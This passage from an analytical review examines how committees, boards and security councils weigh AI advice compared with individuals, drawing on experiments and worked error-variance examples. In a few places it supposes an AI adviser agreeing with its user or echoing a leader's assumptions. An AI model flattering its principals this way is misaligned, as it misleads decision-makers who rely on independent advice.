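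The way groups settled disagreements could explain the whole gap in reliance, even if their members trusted the algorithm no more than people who worked alone. Suppose each member favored the algorithm's answer 60% of the time, as people who worked alone did, and members' views were independent. If groups of three went with their majority and pairs tossed a coin when they disagreed, the groups in this experiment would have matched the algorithm about 63% of the time. They actually matched it 73% of the time, which is about what they would have done if they had settled three quarters of their disagreements in favor of the algorithm's answer.

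However, Chiang and colleagues didn't count how often groups used the algorithm as a tiebreaker. If disagreement makes groups turn to the algorithm, groups with more cognitive diversity should have relied on it more, but they relied on it less. The researchers measured cognitive diversity by how differently a group's members had weighed a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge in an earlier set of predictions. Reliance was 0.60 in the 13 most diverse groups and 0.75 in the other 79 (p = .033).

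This result is weak evidence, though. Chiang and colleagues warn against reading much into only 13 diverse groups, which were no more accurate than the others. Pairs were also more likely to qualify as diverse, because even a group's two most similar members had to have opposing styles, which is much less likely among three people than between two. Most of the 13 were therefore probably pairs, and their size may explain their lower reliance better than their diversity does.

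### Whether the gap is real

People would often have given the same answer as the algorithm without help, so agreement alone doesn't show that it influenced them. In a pilot study, people who judged the same defendants without seeing the algorithm's predictions agreed with it 42.3% of the time. Assuming that seeing a prediction never made anyone move away from it, this baseline implies that the predictions changed individuals' answers in about 31% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. The same calculation gives 53% for groups. The figure for individuals is close to the third of the way that they typically move toward another person's estimate, although the two measures aren't strictly comparable.

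The figure for groups is less certain, because no groups judged the defendants without the algorithm. Discussion alone might have led groups to the algorithm's answers. But unaided groups would have had to agree with the algorithm about 61% of the time for it to have swayed groups no more than individuals. This seems unlikely, since unaided individuals agreed with it only 42% of the time.

Assignment to the two conditions also wasn't fully random. Chiang and colleagues moved 22 people into the individual condition after those people had waited more than five minutes for a group to form. These people may have differed from the other participants, but the difference would have had to be very large to produce the result. If the other 71 individuals relied on the algorithm as much as groups did, the 22 must have matched it only 18% of the time.

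The software also removed group members, but not individuals, who did nothing for two minutes. Inattentive people may therefore have stayed in the individual condition, where random answers would have pulled reliance toward 50%. But more than half of the individuals would have had to answer at random to explain the gap, and everyone had passed an attention check, so the difference between groups and individuals in this experiment is probably real.

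It is less clear how widely the finding applies. The participants were anonymous strangers with no expertise, and they earned little for getting the answer right. They also had to agree before they could finish, so following the machine was an easy way to end a disagreement. The adviser was an old algorithm that gave no reasons and couldn't answer questions. A current AI system can do both, which might make it more persuasive or help a group find its mistakes.

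### Consumers, puzzle-solvers and social workers

Groups may turn to an algorithm partly because they prefer a neutral adviser. *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making* (Ulqinaku, Cakanlar and Sarial Abi, 2025) reports five studies in which consumers chose whether to get a recommendation from an algorithm or a human. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid algorithms, even good ones. People showed less of it when choosing jointly with someone else than when choosing alone. Ulqinaku and colleagues link this to a stronger preference for neutrality in joint decisions. Partners who wanted different things were especially likely to choose the algorithm.

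This fits the tiebreaker account well. If one partner wants a beach holiday and the other wants a city break, a human adviser might seem to take sides, while an algorithm has no obvious reason to. These studies suggest that groups may be more willing to consult an AI, but they don't measure how much weight groups then give its advice.

*Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, found that groups relied on AI less than individuals did when solving logic puzzles. Of the master's students who took part, 22 worked alone and the rest worked in groups of four. Students answered each of the 19 puzzles privately before getting advice from a chatbot that resembled ChatGPT but gave scripted answers with explanations. Its first nine answers were right, to build trust, and six of the remaining ten were wrong.

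Some groups saw the chatbot's answer and then had two minutes to discuss it. Others talked for a minute and agreed on an answer, then saw the chatbot's and had another minute to reconsider.

| | Final accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Chatbot alone | 68.4% |
| Individuals with the chatbot | 69.1% |
| Groups that agreed before seeing its answer | 75.0% |
| Groups that saw its answer before talking | 78.9% |

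People in groups were significantly less likely than individuals to give up a right answer for the chatbot's wrong one, but about as likely to keep a wrong answer when the chatbot was right. Groups that had first agreed on an answer relied on the chatbot less than groups that hadn't, which is consistent with the experiments on timing.

Natali and colleagues had a tiny sample. They report six groups, but their statistics imply seven, of which four agreed first and three didn't. The difference of about 4 points between the two orders could easily be due to chance, as could the groups' lead over the chatbot.

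Still, there is a plausible reason for the contrast with the reoffending experiment. A student who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, so the group has less need for a tiebreaker. People predicting whether a stranger will commit another crime can't prove their answers to each other.

Professional teams also don't necessarily defer to an algorithm. Grimon and Mills (2026, *Better Together?*) ran a field experiment with child-protection teams in a large Colorado county. Every weekday morning, teams of about five social workers went through new reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decided which families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the team could look up an algorithm's score from 1 to 20, based mainly on the family's past contact with social services. The score predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within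 two years. Someone, usually the supervisor, looked it up after the team had heard the whole report, and the team then discussed the case until it reached a unanimous decision. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months.

Access to the score reduced children's later hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. The teams didn't investigate more families or become more likely to investigate children with high scores, but they got better at choosing which cases to investigate. With the score available, the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards, and investigators more often found injuries on the children they visited. The teams' notes also mentioned family structure and recent changes more often. Grimon and Mills think that the score saved the teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more attention for the new report.

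These teams had several advantages over the groups in the reoffending experiment. They knew the details of the current allegation, which the algorithm didn't use, and managers had trained them not to decide by the score alone. State law also required them to investigate some reports and barred them from investigating others, whatever the score. The algorithm gave a score rather than a recommendation, so a divided team had no single answer to adopt.

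Grimon and Mills couldn't compare teams with individuals, because state law requires teams to make these decisions, but they did compare teams of different sizes. Larger teams seemed to reduce some disparities between groups of children more, but the overall benefit of the score didn't differ reliably with team size, and the county hadn't assigned team sizes at random. The experiment shows that teams can use an algorithm well without deferring to it, but not whether one social worker with the same score would have deferred more.

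### AI devil's advocates

If groups accept an AI's answer too easily, one remedy might be a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the prevailing view to test it. People often play this role unconvincingly because they don't believe what they are saying. They may also worry about annoying their colleagues, whereas a language model doesn't have to fit in with the group.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), 350 people in 120 groups again predicted reoffending. This time everyone first made a private prediction, then saw an algorithm's prediction and discussed the case, and the group decided by majority vote. Some groups had no devil's advocate, and the others had one of four versions that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The devil's advocate argued against either the algorithm or the group's initial majority, and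 it either posted three criticisms at the start or joined in throughout the discussion.

None of the four versions of the devil's advocate significantly reduced over-reliance. The version that argued against the algorithm throughout the discussion made groups more accurate than those without a devil's advocate, by 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about 7 percentage points. But this result was barely significant (p = .047) and was one of twelve similar comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. The interactive versions seemed to reduce over-reliance compared with the ones that only spoke at the start, but the difference was not significant (p = .063).

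The version that criticized the algorithm only at the start may have made groups follow the algorithm's correct predictions more often (p = .062). If this effect is real, it may be because weak objections make a prediction look stronger.

Chiang and colleagues had deliberately made the algorithm less accurate for Black defendants with few previous offenses, by removing them from its training data. In the experiment, it was right about only 37.5% of these defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others. The practice cases included none of them, so participants had no chance to discover the problem. The gain in accuracy came mostly from the other defendants. This isn't surprising, because the devil's advocate was given the algorithm's prediction but no information about its training, so it had no basis for arguing harder when the algorithm was more likely to be wrong.

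The groups with the most accurate version of the devil's advocate also talked much longer, felt that they had performed worst and rated their teammates' information as less useful. A committee that judged a devil's advocate by how the meeting felt might therefore drop the most helpful one. Some participants lost patience when the devil's advocate repeated itself or asked about facts that nobody had.

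The experiment didn't test individuals working alone, so it can't show whether a devil's advocate closes the gap between groups and individuals. Current models are far stronger than GPT-3.5 and might argue better.

Other studies have given language models a similar role for a different purpose. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) examines how an AI devil's advocate affects people's willingness to speak up, sense of safety and satisfaction in groups where some members have more power than others. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studies AI counterarguments and mediation as ways to support an outnumbered minority. Helping a junior member object might also help a group catch an AI's mistakes, but these studies address a separate question.

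### Why the results differ from those with human advice

The reoffending experiment differs from the 2012 and 2019 experiments on human advice in at least five ways, any of which could have reversed the result.

| | Human advice (2012 and 2019) | AI advice (2023) | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Pairs agreed on an answer before seeing the advice | The prediction was on screen from the start | Teams adopt early advice more readily (*Timing of Algorithmic Advice*); groups that agreed first relied on a chatbot less (Natali and colleagues) |
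| Need for a tiebreaker | None, since the pair could keep its answer | Groups had to settle on yes or no | Some groups used the algorithm this way, but diverse groups relied on it less (Chiang and colleagues) |
| Task | Estimating numbers, so partners could compromise | Choosing between two answers, which nobody could prove | A wrong chatbot misled groups less than individuals on puzzles with provable answers (Natali and colleagues) |
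| Measure | Movement away from a first answer | Agreement with the algorithm, including agreement that would have happened anyway | Explains the result only if unaided groups would have agreed with the algorithm about 61% of the time |
| Kind of adviser | Other participants | An algorithm with a visible track record | People are less averse to algorithms in joint choices (Ulqinaku and colleagues) |

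The best explanation seems to be a combination of timing and the need for a tiebreaker. Both matter because a group has to agree, which can work for or against the adviser. Suppose two partners would each accept a piece of advice 60% of the time, independently of each other. If they have already agreed on an answer and change it only when both want to, they accept the advice 36% of the time. If they have no answer yet and let the adviser settle their disagreements, they accept it 84% of the time. They trust the adviser equally in both cases, but when they disagree, they keep their own answer in the first case and take the adviser's in the second.

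This explanation doesn't depend on the adviser being an AI. It also fits Fahr and Irlenbusch's experiment on information cascades, where groups had no earlier answer to defend, and Larson and colleagues' prediction about pairs without a prior consensus.

But timing can't be the only explanation. Some of the groups in the puzzle experiment saw the chatbot's answer before they talked, and groups as a whole were still less likely than individuals to let it mislead them. A group probably needs a tiebreaker only when its members can't settle the question by argument. Argument can't settle many of the questions committees decide, such as whether a new product will sell or a rival will back down, because nobody can check the answer until later.

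There is less evidence that groups treat an AI differently from a human adviser. The consumer studies measured which adviser people chose, but people may also react to the AI's role in the discussion. Chiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which an AI could talk and vote like any other member of the group. People gave it a secondary role because it wasn't very good at taking part in the discussion. An AI that takes part as a member may have less influence than one that gives a prediction from outside the group, at least when it is bad at discussion.

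An experiment could separate these explanations by giving individuals and groups the same advice on the same yes-or-no questions. Everyone would answer privately first, so the researchers could see who changed their mind. Half of the participants would hear that the advice came from an AI, and half that it came from a person with the same track record. Half of the groups would see the advice before they agreed on an answer, and half afterwards. Other groups would get no advice, to show how often they would have reached the adviser's answer anyway. In a final set of groups, members would see the advice early and discuss it, but one member, picked at random, would decide, so there would be no tie to break.

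If timing explains the difference between groups and individuals, groups should rely more than individuals on early advice and less on late advice, whoever it comes from. If the kind of adviser explains it, groups should give more weight to advice labeled as an AI's at both times. If groups mainly want a tiebreaker, their extra reliance on early advice should shrink or disappear when one member decides.

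## Executive committees and boards with AI advisers

Suppose an executive committee of eight has to forecast next year's sales and can consult an AI. The group-size formula that Schultze and colleagues proposed in 2019 predicts that the committee will give the AI very little weight. It could then make a worse forecast than one of its members would have made alone with the same AI.

### A worked prediction for eight people

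Let one executive's errors have a variance of 1, and let any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the committee averages its members' opinions, its own forecast has an error variance of

(1 + 7 × 0.5) ÷ 8 = 0.5625.

The AI has an error variance of 0.25, so its typical error is half the size of one executive's, and its errors are unrelated to the committee's. Bailey and colleagues found that individuals give a weight of 0.48 to advisers whose description suggests high quality. If executives working alone treat the AI this way, the formula predicts that the committee will give it a weight of

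(1 ÷ 9) × (0.48 ÷ 0.50) = 0.107.

| | One executive | Committee of eight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Error variance before the advice | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Predicted weight on the AI | 0.48 | 0.107 |
| Error variance after the advice | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Best weight on the AI | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Error variance at the best weight | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The committee's forecasts are more accurate than the individual's before they see the AI's forecast, but less accurate afterwards. If one executive's forecasts typically miss by 10%, the committee's initially miss by 7.5%. After seeing the AI's forecast, the executive misses by 5.7% and the committee by 6.7%. The committee would have missed by 5% if it had copied the AI, and by about 4% if it had given the AI's forecast the best weight.

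This prediction depends on extrapolating from a formula that researchers have tested only on pairs. The committee does worse than the individual only if it gives the AI a weight below about 0.26, and the formula predicts 0.32 for a pair with the same AI. If a committee of eight also gave it 0.32, because people pay little attention to the size of their own group, its error variance would be 0.29, slightly lower than the individual's.

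The committee might instead rely on the AI more than individuals do, as the groups that predicted reoffending did. It then risks following the AI's errors. With an AI this accurate, that risk is smaller on average than the risk of ignoring it, since even complete copying gives an error variance of 0.25. Copying does worse than giving the AI the formula's small weight only when the AI's error variance is above 0.45. But a committee that copies the AI has no protection when the AI is badly wrong.

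Members could also consult the AI separately before they meet. If each of the eight gave it a weight of 0.48 and the committee averaged their revised forecasts, the AI's weight in the average would also be 0.48. The error variance would be 0.21, close to the best possible. Some directors already prepare this way. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI*, a Swiss board chair describes running the board papers through ChatGPT before meetings to generate questions and options. The risk is that eight people who have all consulted the same AI will mistake their agreement for eight independent opinions.

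### How good and how persuasive AI advisers are now

The worked example assumes an AI much better than any one executive, which is reasonable for forecasts of public events. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, practically a tie (p = 0.935). They had won by 1.25 points in the spring and by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

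The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from a different test. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, so an AI that matches them should forecast much better than a typical manager. One weakness of the comparison is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since.

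A committee can't assume that any AI it buys will be this good. When Wilson combined all 274 AI systems into one team, the team lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question. The questions in these contests are also about public events. Next year's sales may depend on a delayed product or an unhappy customer that only the committee knows about, and unless someone tells the AI, the error variance of its sales forecast could be far above 0.25.

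Today's AI advisers can also give their reasons and answer each member's objections, whereas the advice in the experiments behind the group-size formula was just numbers on paper. Yaniv proposed that people discount advice because they can't see the reasons for it. If so, they should discount an AI's advice less.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it in writing with an AI or a human, and rate their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They shifted ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate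 study of real donations to charity, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write and how fast. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An AI that speaks aloud in a meeting might therefore lose much of its advantage, while one that exchanges messages with directors beforehand would keep it. Even with those limits, though, the AI was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and few committees have a member who is that persuasive.

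Executives might be harder to persuade about their own business than members of the public are about government policy. The AI's advantage over humans was only slightly smaller with people who were fairly knowledgeable about the issue (5.4 points) than with those who knew less (7.0 points). The researchers told the AI which side to argue, so its success is not evidence that its side was right.

A persuasive AI adviser could stop a committee from discounting advice and still leave it worse off. Suppose the AI argues well enough to get a weight of 0.69 on every question, which is the best weight when its error variance is 0.25. On questions where that is its error variance, the committee's error variance falls to 0.17. But suppose that on other questions the AI lacks some inside information and its error variance is 4. The committee's error variance on those rises to 1.97, compared with 0.49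 at the formula's weight of 0.107. If more than about one question in six is of the second kind, the committee would have done better to keep discounting the advice. It gains most if it can tell the two kinds of question apart, but in the reoffending experiment groups were no better at this than individuals.

### Executives who consulted ChatGPT

Only a few studies have looked at managers using AI advice, and none compares a committee with an individual who gets the same advice. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) is the closest to the standard experiment. Nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price, then either talked to their peers or consulted ChatGPT, and forecast again. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and too confident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to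 peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved.

This experiment compared two sources of advice, not groups with individuals as judges, so it can't show whether a committee would have resisted or adopted ChatGPT's optimism. It also involved only Nvidia's shares, and extra optimism would have looked justified in a month when their price rose sharply.

Still, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found independent evidence, in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, that language models of that time gave too much weight to recent trends when forecasting share returns. The models' forecasts were too optimistic on average, and their ranges were too narrow. An executive who asked such a model about a fast-rising share would have received advice with a systematic error, while the simple formula for the best weight assumes that advice has no such error. Parra-Moyano and colleagues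 also suggest that the executives treated ChatGPT as an authority, whereas talking to peers made them wary of looking foolish or getting carried away.

Stadler and Reeves (2025), in *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, brought ChatGPT into the executive meetings of Giesswein, an Austrian maker of wool sneakers with revenue of $85 million. For about a year from October 2023, they tried three methods: giving ChatGPT the agenda in advance and showing the team its suggestions, writing prompts during the discussion, and putting the team's questions to it after the meeting. The company was making large decisions at the time, including whether to close its Austrian factory and outsource all production.

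When the researchers pasted the agenda or the executives' questions into ChatGPT, the team found the answers obvious, but they found it very useful when an adviser with experience in strategy guided it. The researchers were surprised that its clumsiness helped most. The executives had worked together for decades and could almost finish each other's sentences, and waiting for ChatGPT made them stop and think. This fits Fisher's finding that groups made better decisions when someone interrupted them with advice.

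The executives also began to depend on ChatGPT's lists. Before one announcement, it gave them a long list of things to deal with but left out the legal implications. Stadler and Reeves think the team might normally have raised these but had come to assume the list was complete, which they call the "completeness illusion". The weight-of-advice measure can't detect this kind of over-reliance, because the harm came from a subject the adviser never mentioned.

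Giesswein provides weak evidence of how much ChatGPT helped. The researchers judged its usefulness from interviews with the two brothers who run the company, had no comparison team, and supplied the human adviser who made the tool work. The missed legal issue is more concrete, but it happened only once.

Some boards consult an AI after they have decided. INSEAD Knowledge draws on conversations with more than 50 board chairs, vice chairs and committee heads, very few of whom had made AI part of their board work. A Finnish chair asked ChatGPT to review the outcome of a two-day strategy retreat. ChatGPT's recommendations matched the board's, which made the board more confident. A Dutch chair had Anthropic's Claude re-examine four of her board's conclusions. Claude agreed with three, and the board then debated the fourth in more depth.

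The Dutch case is encouraging because the board took a late objection seriously, whereas the 2012 and 2019 experiments suggest that a group with a prior consensus will mostly ignore late advice. This may be partly because the AI disputed only one of the four conclusions, so the board didn't have to redo all of its work. The Finnish case is more worrying. A language model that has just read a board's conclusions isn't independent of them, so its agreement is a weaker reason for confidence than an independent adviser's would be. It may also tend to agree with its user. The board would have learned more by asking ChatGPT for recommendations before showing it the directors' conclusions.

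### Individuals and pairs at Procter & Gamble

The largest experiment on professionals that includes both individuals and groups took place at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) asked 791 employees to spend a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one commercial specialist and one research and development specialist. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs had a tool based on GPT-4. Expert evaluators, who didn't know who had used AI, rated the proposals from 1 to 10.

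| | Number of proposals | Quality compared with individuals without AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Individuals without AI | 154 | 0 |
| Pairs without AI | 115 | +0.24 |
| Individuals with AI | 155 | +0.37 |
| Pairs with AI | 126 | +0.39 |

AI improved individuals' proposals by 0.37 standard deviations and pairs' proposals by 0.15, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The smaller gain doesn't seem to be another case of the older finding that pairs make less use of advice. Pairs' proposals grew by about 500 words when they had AI, as individuals' did, and in both conditions many proposals kept more than three quarters of the AI's text.

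More likely, the AI and the human partner contributed some of the same things, so having both added little. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate very roughly that 60% of the AI's benefit to individuals came from replacing what a teammate would have contributed. Under the averaging formulas, too, a good adviser improves a pair's answer less than an individual's, even when the pair and the individual both use the advice perfectly. The difference between the two gains could also be due to chance, since a rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.17.

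One part of the experiment is closer to what boards do. Before developing a proposal, participants came up with five ideas and picked one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs who had AI. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time. The ideas were better with AI, so the chosen ones were better too. But boards spend more time choosing between other people's proposals than inventing their own, and AI users were a little worse at choosing. The researchers suggest that people may judge ideas less carefully when an AI helped produce them, or that the AI's praise made them too fond of their first ideas. They also note that participants may not have used the AI for this step.

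Participants with AI were 9 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to rank in the top 10%, even though their proposals were better. AI advice therefore does not always inflate confidence, although ChatGPT made executives too confident in the Nvidia experiment. Perhaps people feel less sure when they submit text that an AI wrote than when they adjust their own number.

### AI boards and an AI director

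*Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at INSEAD and the Wharton School compared six boards of human executives with one made up entirely of AI agents. Each board received the same papers on the same business problem and held a meeting. Independent experts and AI assessors then scored the boards on eight criteria: the quality of the decision, how practical it was, collective learning, participation, use of facts, fairness of the process, depth of exploration and the chair's performance. The AI board scored higher than the human boards on nearly every criterion. The assessors found that the humans went back and forth over options, made little use of their papers and seldom set concrete targets. They thought the AI board was weaker at the informal and personal side of governance.

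The comparison provides limited evidence. The researchers ran only one AI board, so nobody knows how much its score would vary between runs. The case had no later outcome to check the decision against, so the assessors judged how the meeting went and how good the decision looked. Several of the criteria reward things that language models do easily, such as citing figures from the documents and giving every participant a turn. AI assessors may also prefer the way AI systems write. The result suggests that an AI would be useful for preparing a meeting, which is the use *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* recommends, but it doesn't show how a human board would treat the AI's advice.

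The same article mentions a poll of 500 chief executives in which 94% believed that AI could give better counsel than at least one of their board members. That is easy to agree with on a board of eight or ten, since a chief executive need only think poorly of one director. Still, the result suggests that many chief executives would be willing to listen to advice from AI.

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, has gone further and given an AI a vote on its board. The fund owns many of the country's largest state companies, and the Prime Minister chairs its board. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, an AI system called SKAI joined the board on 26 September 2025 and took part in six of the seven meetings the board held in the rest of that year. The fund announced the appointment a week later in *First in the Region* (2025), which describes SKAI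 as an independent director with voting rights. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and analyzes the fund's documents and the board's decisions since 2008. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as one of eight members.

The appointment is therefore real, but a vote gives SKAI little direct power. The eight-member board decides by simple majority, or five votes, so SKAI's vote changes the result only when exactly four of the other seven members are in favor. If each of those seven independently supported 90% of proposals, this would happen on about 2% of proposals. SKAI could have much more influence through its analysis, if the other directors read it before they vote. But the fund doesn't publish how SKAI has voted or whether it has changed anyone's mind. In 2025, 16 of the board's 21 meetings were absentee votes, with no discussion for an adviser to join.

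SKAI's independence is also doubtful. It runs on a supercomputer owned by one of the fund's companies. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told the news agency Fergana that people will set its prompts and that outsiders will never learn the wording. Human directors can be beholden to management too, but management can't usually rewrite their instructions before a meeting.

### How real committees differ from groups in experiments

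The members of an executive committee know different things (the finance director understands costs, the head of sales understands customers), so their errors may be less correlated than those of students guessing the same percentages. If the correlation between the eight members' errors were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the committee's error variance would be 0.30 and the best weight on the AI would fall from 0.69 to 0.55. That is still about five times the weight the group-size formula predicts the committee would give it.

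AI could also reduce these differences. At Procter & Gamble, commercial specialists who worked alone without AI proposed mostly commercial ideas, and technical specialists proposed technical ones. With AI, both groups proposed ideas that were about equally technical. Dell'Acqua and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it probably is for one person working alone. For a committee it has a disadvantage, because members whose views have all moved toward the same AI's have less to correct in each other.

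Many executive committees only advise the chief executive, who then decides. The judge is then an individual, who might give the AI's advice a weight of 0.48, where a true committee would give it 0.107. Chief executives are also the most likely to have consulted an AI already. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026) cites a large international survey which found that they use AI more often than other executives do. The paper models a chief executive who has an AI and must choose whether to handle a problem alone or bring it to the board. A good enough AI might therefore make the chief executive less inclined to consult the board, reducing the board's influence.

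When only the chief executive has consulted the AI, its influence on the group depends on how much influence the chief executive has. If the chief executive gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.48 and all eight members' opinions then count equally, the advice has a weight of 0.06 in the final answer. If the chief executive's opinion counts for half, that weight rises to 0.24, and colleagues may not realize that any of the answer came from an AI. They may also hesitate to criticize the advice, because doing so means criticizing their boss.

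Whoever supplies the AI's information has similar power. One chair asked the researchers at INSEAD Knowledge how an AI could make a board more independent of management if it had learned only from management's data. The researchers also describe a company whose board approved a safety plan based on surveys of employees. Accidents fell among employees but rose at sites run by contractors, whom the surveys had left out. An AI that had read the same surveys would probably have made the same mistake, and the board would have taken its agreement as confirmation.

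In experiments, group members usually all want to be right, but in a company, the head of one division may want money that would otherwise go to another. A neutral AI might appeal to both sides, as algorithms did to the consumers whom Ulqinaku and colleagues studied. But each side can also ask its own AI to build the best case for what it already wants. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests of persuasion could come to depend on who has the most powerful AI. Inside a committee, that might favor the division with the better AI, even if another division has a better plan.

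AI might also reduce a dominant member's influence. At Procter & Gamble, pairs working without AI tended to produce either clearly technical or clearly commercial proposals, probably because one partner's view prevailed. Pairs with AI produced proposals that were more evenly spread between the two. INSEAD Knowledge describes a Swiss industrial company that uses AI to track how long each director speaks, and one such tool recommended giving one director less time to speak and others more.

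Unlike participants in an experiment, directors can face legal action over their decisions. Megan Pantelides, of the consultancy Board Intelligence, told Stern that human directors remain responsible for exercising independent judgement. She also warned that if an AI records everything in a boardroom, investors who sue might obtain the record. The International Holding Company, in Abu Dhabi, already includes its AI board observer's contributions in the minutes. Such records could push directors to follow the AI's advice, since ignoring a written warning would look bad in court if the decision failed. They could also lead directors to avoid asking the AI, to keep warnings off the record. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger.

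Finally, committees use the same adviser repeatedly and can learn how good it is. Kim and colleagues found that groups no longer took less advice than individuals once both could see how forecasts had turned out. But learning requires many outcomes. If the AI and the committee have the error variances in the worked example, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the committee would need about 50 forecasts with known results to have an 80% chance of showing that the AI is more accurate. A committee that forecasts monthly sales for five products would have enough results within a year. A board that considers two acquisitions a year would need 25 years, and it would have replaced the AI many times by then. Without such a record, repeated use may only make people comfortable with the adviser, as it did at Giesswein.

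## National security councils with AI advisers

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the US National Security Council advises the President, assesses risks and makes recommendations, but it doesn't make final decisions. The President presides at its meetings, and the statute contains nothing about voting. In the terms of the experiments, the President is the judge and the other members are advisers. Research on group judges is still relevant because members often try to agree on a recommendation before the President decides.

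Britain comes closer to having a group make the decision. Around 2011, Sir Gus O'Donnell, then the country's most senior civil servant, and Sir Peter Ricketts, its National Security Adviser, told an official inquiry that the National Security Council took decisions on strategy in Afghanistan, but that policy on military intervention "would be settled in Cabinet" (*Statement from Sir Gus O'Donnell and Sir Peter Ricketts*). Ministers are bound by what they decide together, but they aren't equals. The Prime Minister chairs the council and, according to the government's *List of Cabinet Committees* (2025), chooses who sits on each committee.

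Israeli law specifies who can decide to start a war, and the Knesset (parliament) has changed that law. INSS's *Who Will Make the Decision?* explains that the whole government once held this power. A 2018 law gave it to the security cabinet, a smaller committee of ministers, and let the prime minister and defense minister decide alone in extreme circumstances. World Israel News' *Only cabinet majority can declare war, not prime minister, says amended law* reports that the Knesset soon repealed the clause about the two ministers, by 77 votes to 16. The security cabinet approved the declaration of war in October 2023, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Security cabinet approves declaration of war*.

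These rules could affect how much influence an adviser has. If an individual would give advice a weight of 0.30, the 2019 group-size formula predicts that two ministers would give it 0.20 and a cabinet of eleven would give it 0.05.

### Three routes for AI advice

An AI could advise only the leader. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) expects a model built around the Oval Office. The judge would then be one person, like the single executive in the sales example, who gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.48.

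Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI may hand leaders back "their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". In the sales example, the executive's error variance fell from 1 to 0.33. A president who gave an equally good AI the same weight would gain as much, but could lose that gain if the AI only repeated what the president already thought.

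If the AI shifts its answer halfway toward the President's opinion, the same weight on its advice leaves an error variance of 0.59, because the President moves only 24% of the way toward the answer the AI would otherwise have given. To get the full benefit, the President would have to move past the shifted answer, going 1.6 times the distance from the original opinion to that answer. That is very unlikely, because the small disagreement would look like confirmation of the President's opinion.

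Advice could also go to each member before the meeting. In Britain, guidance for officials released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) already requires papers for the council to reach ministers 48 hours ahead, so an AI's analysis could arrive with them. Each minister would then read it individually, and the AI would have much more influence than if it first advised the ministers after they had agreed as a group.

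Council members who have read the same AI analysis will agree more than their own knowledge justifies. Suppose one minister thinks there is a 20% chance that an adversary will back down, another thinks 60%, and the AI's estimate is 70%. If each moves 48% of the way toward the AI's estimate, they arrive at the meeting with estimates of 44% and about 65%. The gap between them has shrunk from 40 points to about 21, and it would have shrunk by the same amount if the AI's estimate had been 5%. A leader who takes agreement as a sign of accuracy would be equally reassured in both cases.

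The last possibility is that the council hears from the AI after forming a recommendation. Judging by the experiments on pairs, a group will mostly ignore advice at this stage, but the effect should differ between countries. A British cabinet that has agreed would have to reopen its own decision to take the advice. An American president who hasn't decided yet could treat the council and the AI as two advisers who disagree. Soll and Mannes found that people tend to average two estimates when neither is their own. A late objection should therefore have more influence in Washington than in London, provided it reaches the President before he or she has taken a side.

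Advice that seems to reach ministers early may still come late in their officials' work. In the system that O'Donnell and Ricketts described, the National Security Adviser chaired a weekly meeting of senior officials who prepared the council's papers. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses secret intelligence, gave ministers a judgement already "agreed across Government". If an AI joined only at the ministers' meeting, its advice would have to compete with at least one existing consensus.

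Governments have published little about which route they plan to use. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders security agencies to adopt AI faster and covers contracts, testing, computing and training. Its public text has no provision on AI advice to the President or the council, but the memorandum also orders a classified annex.

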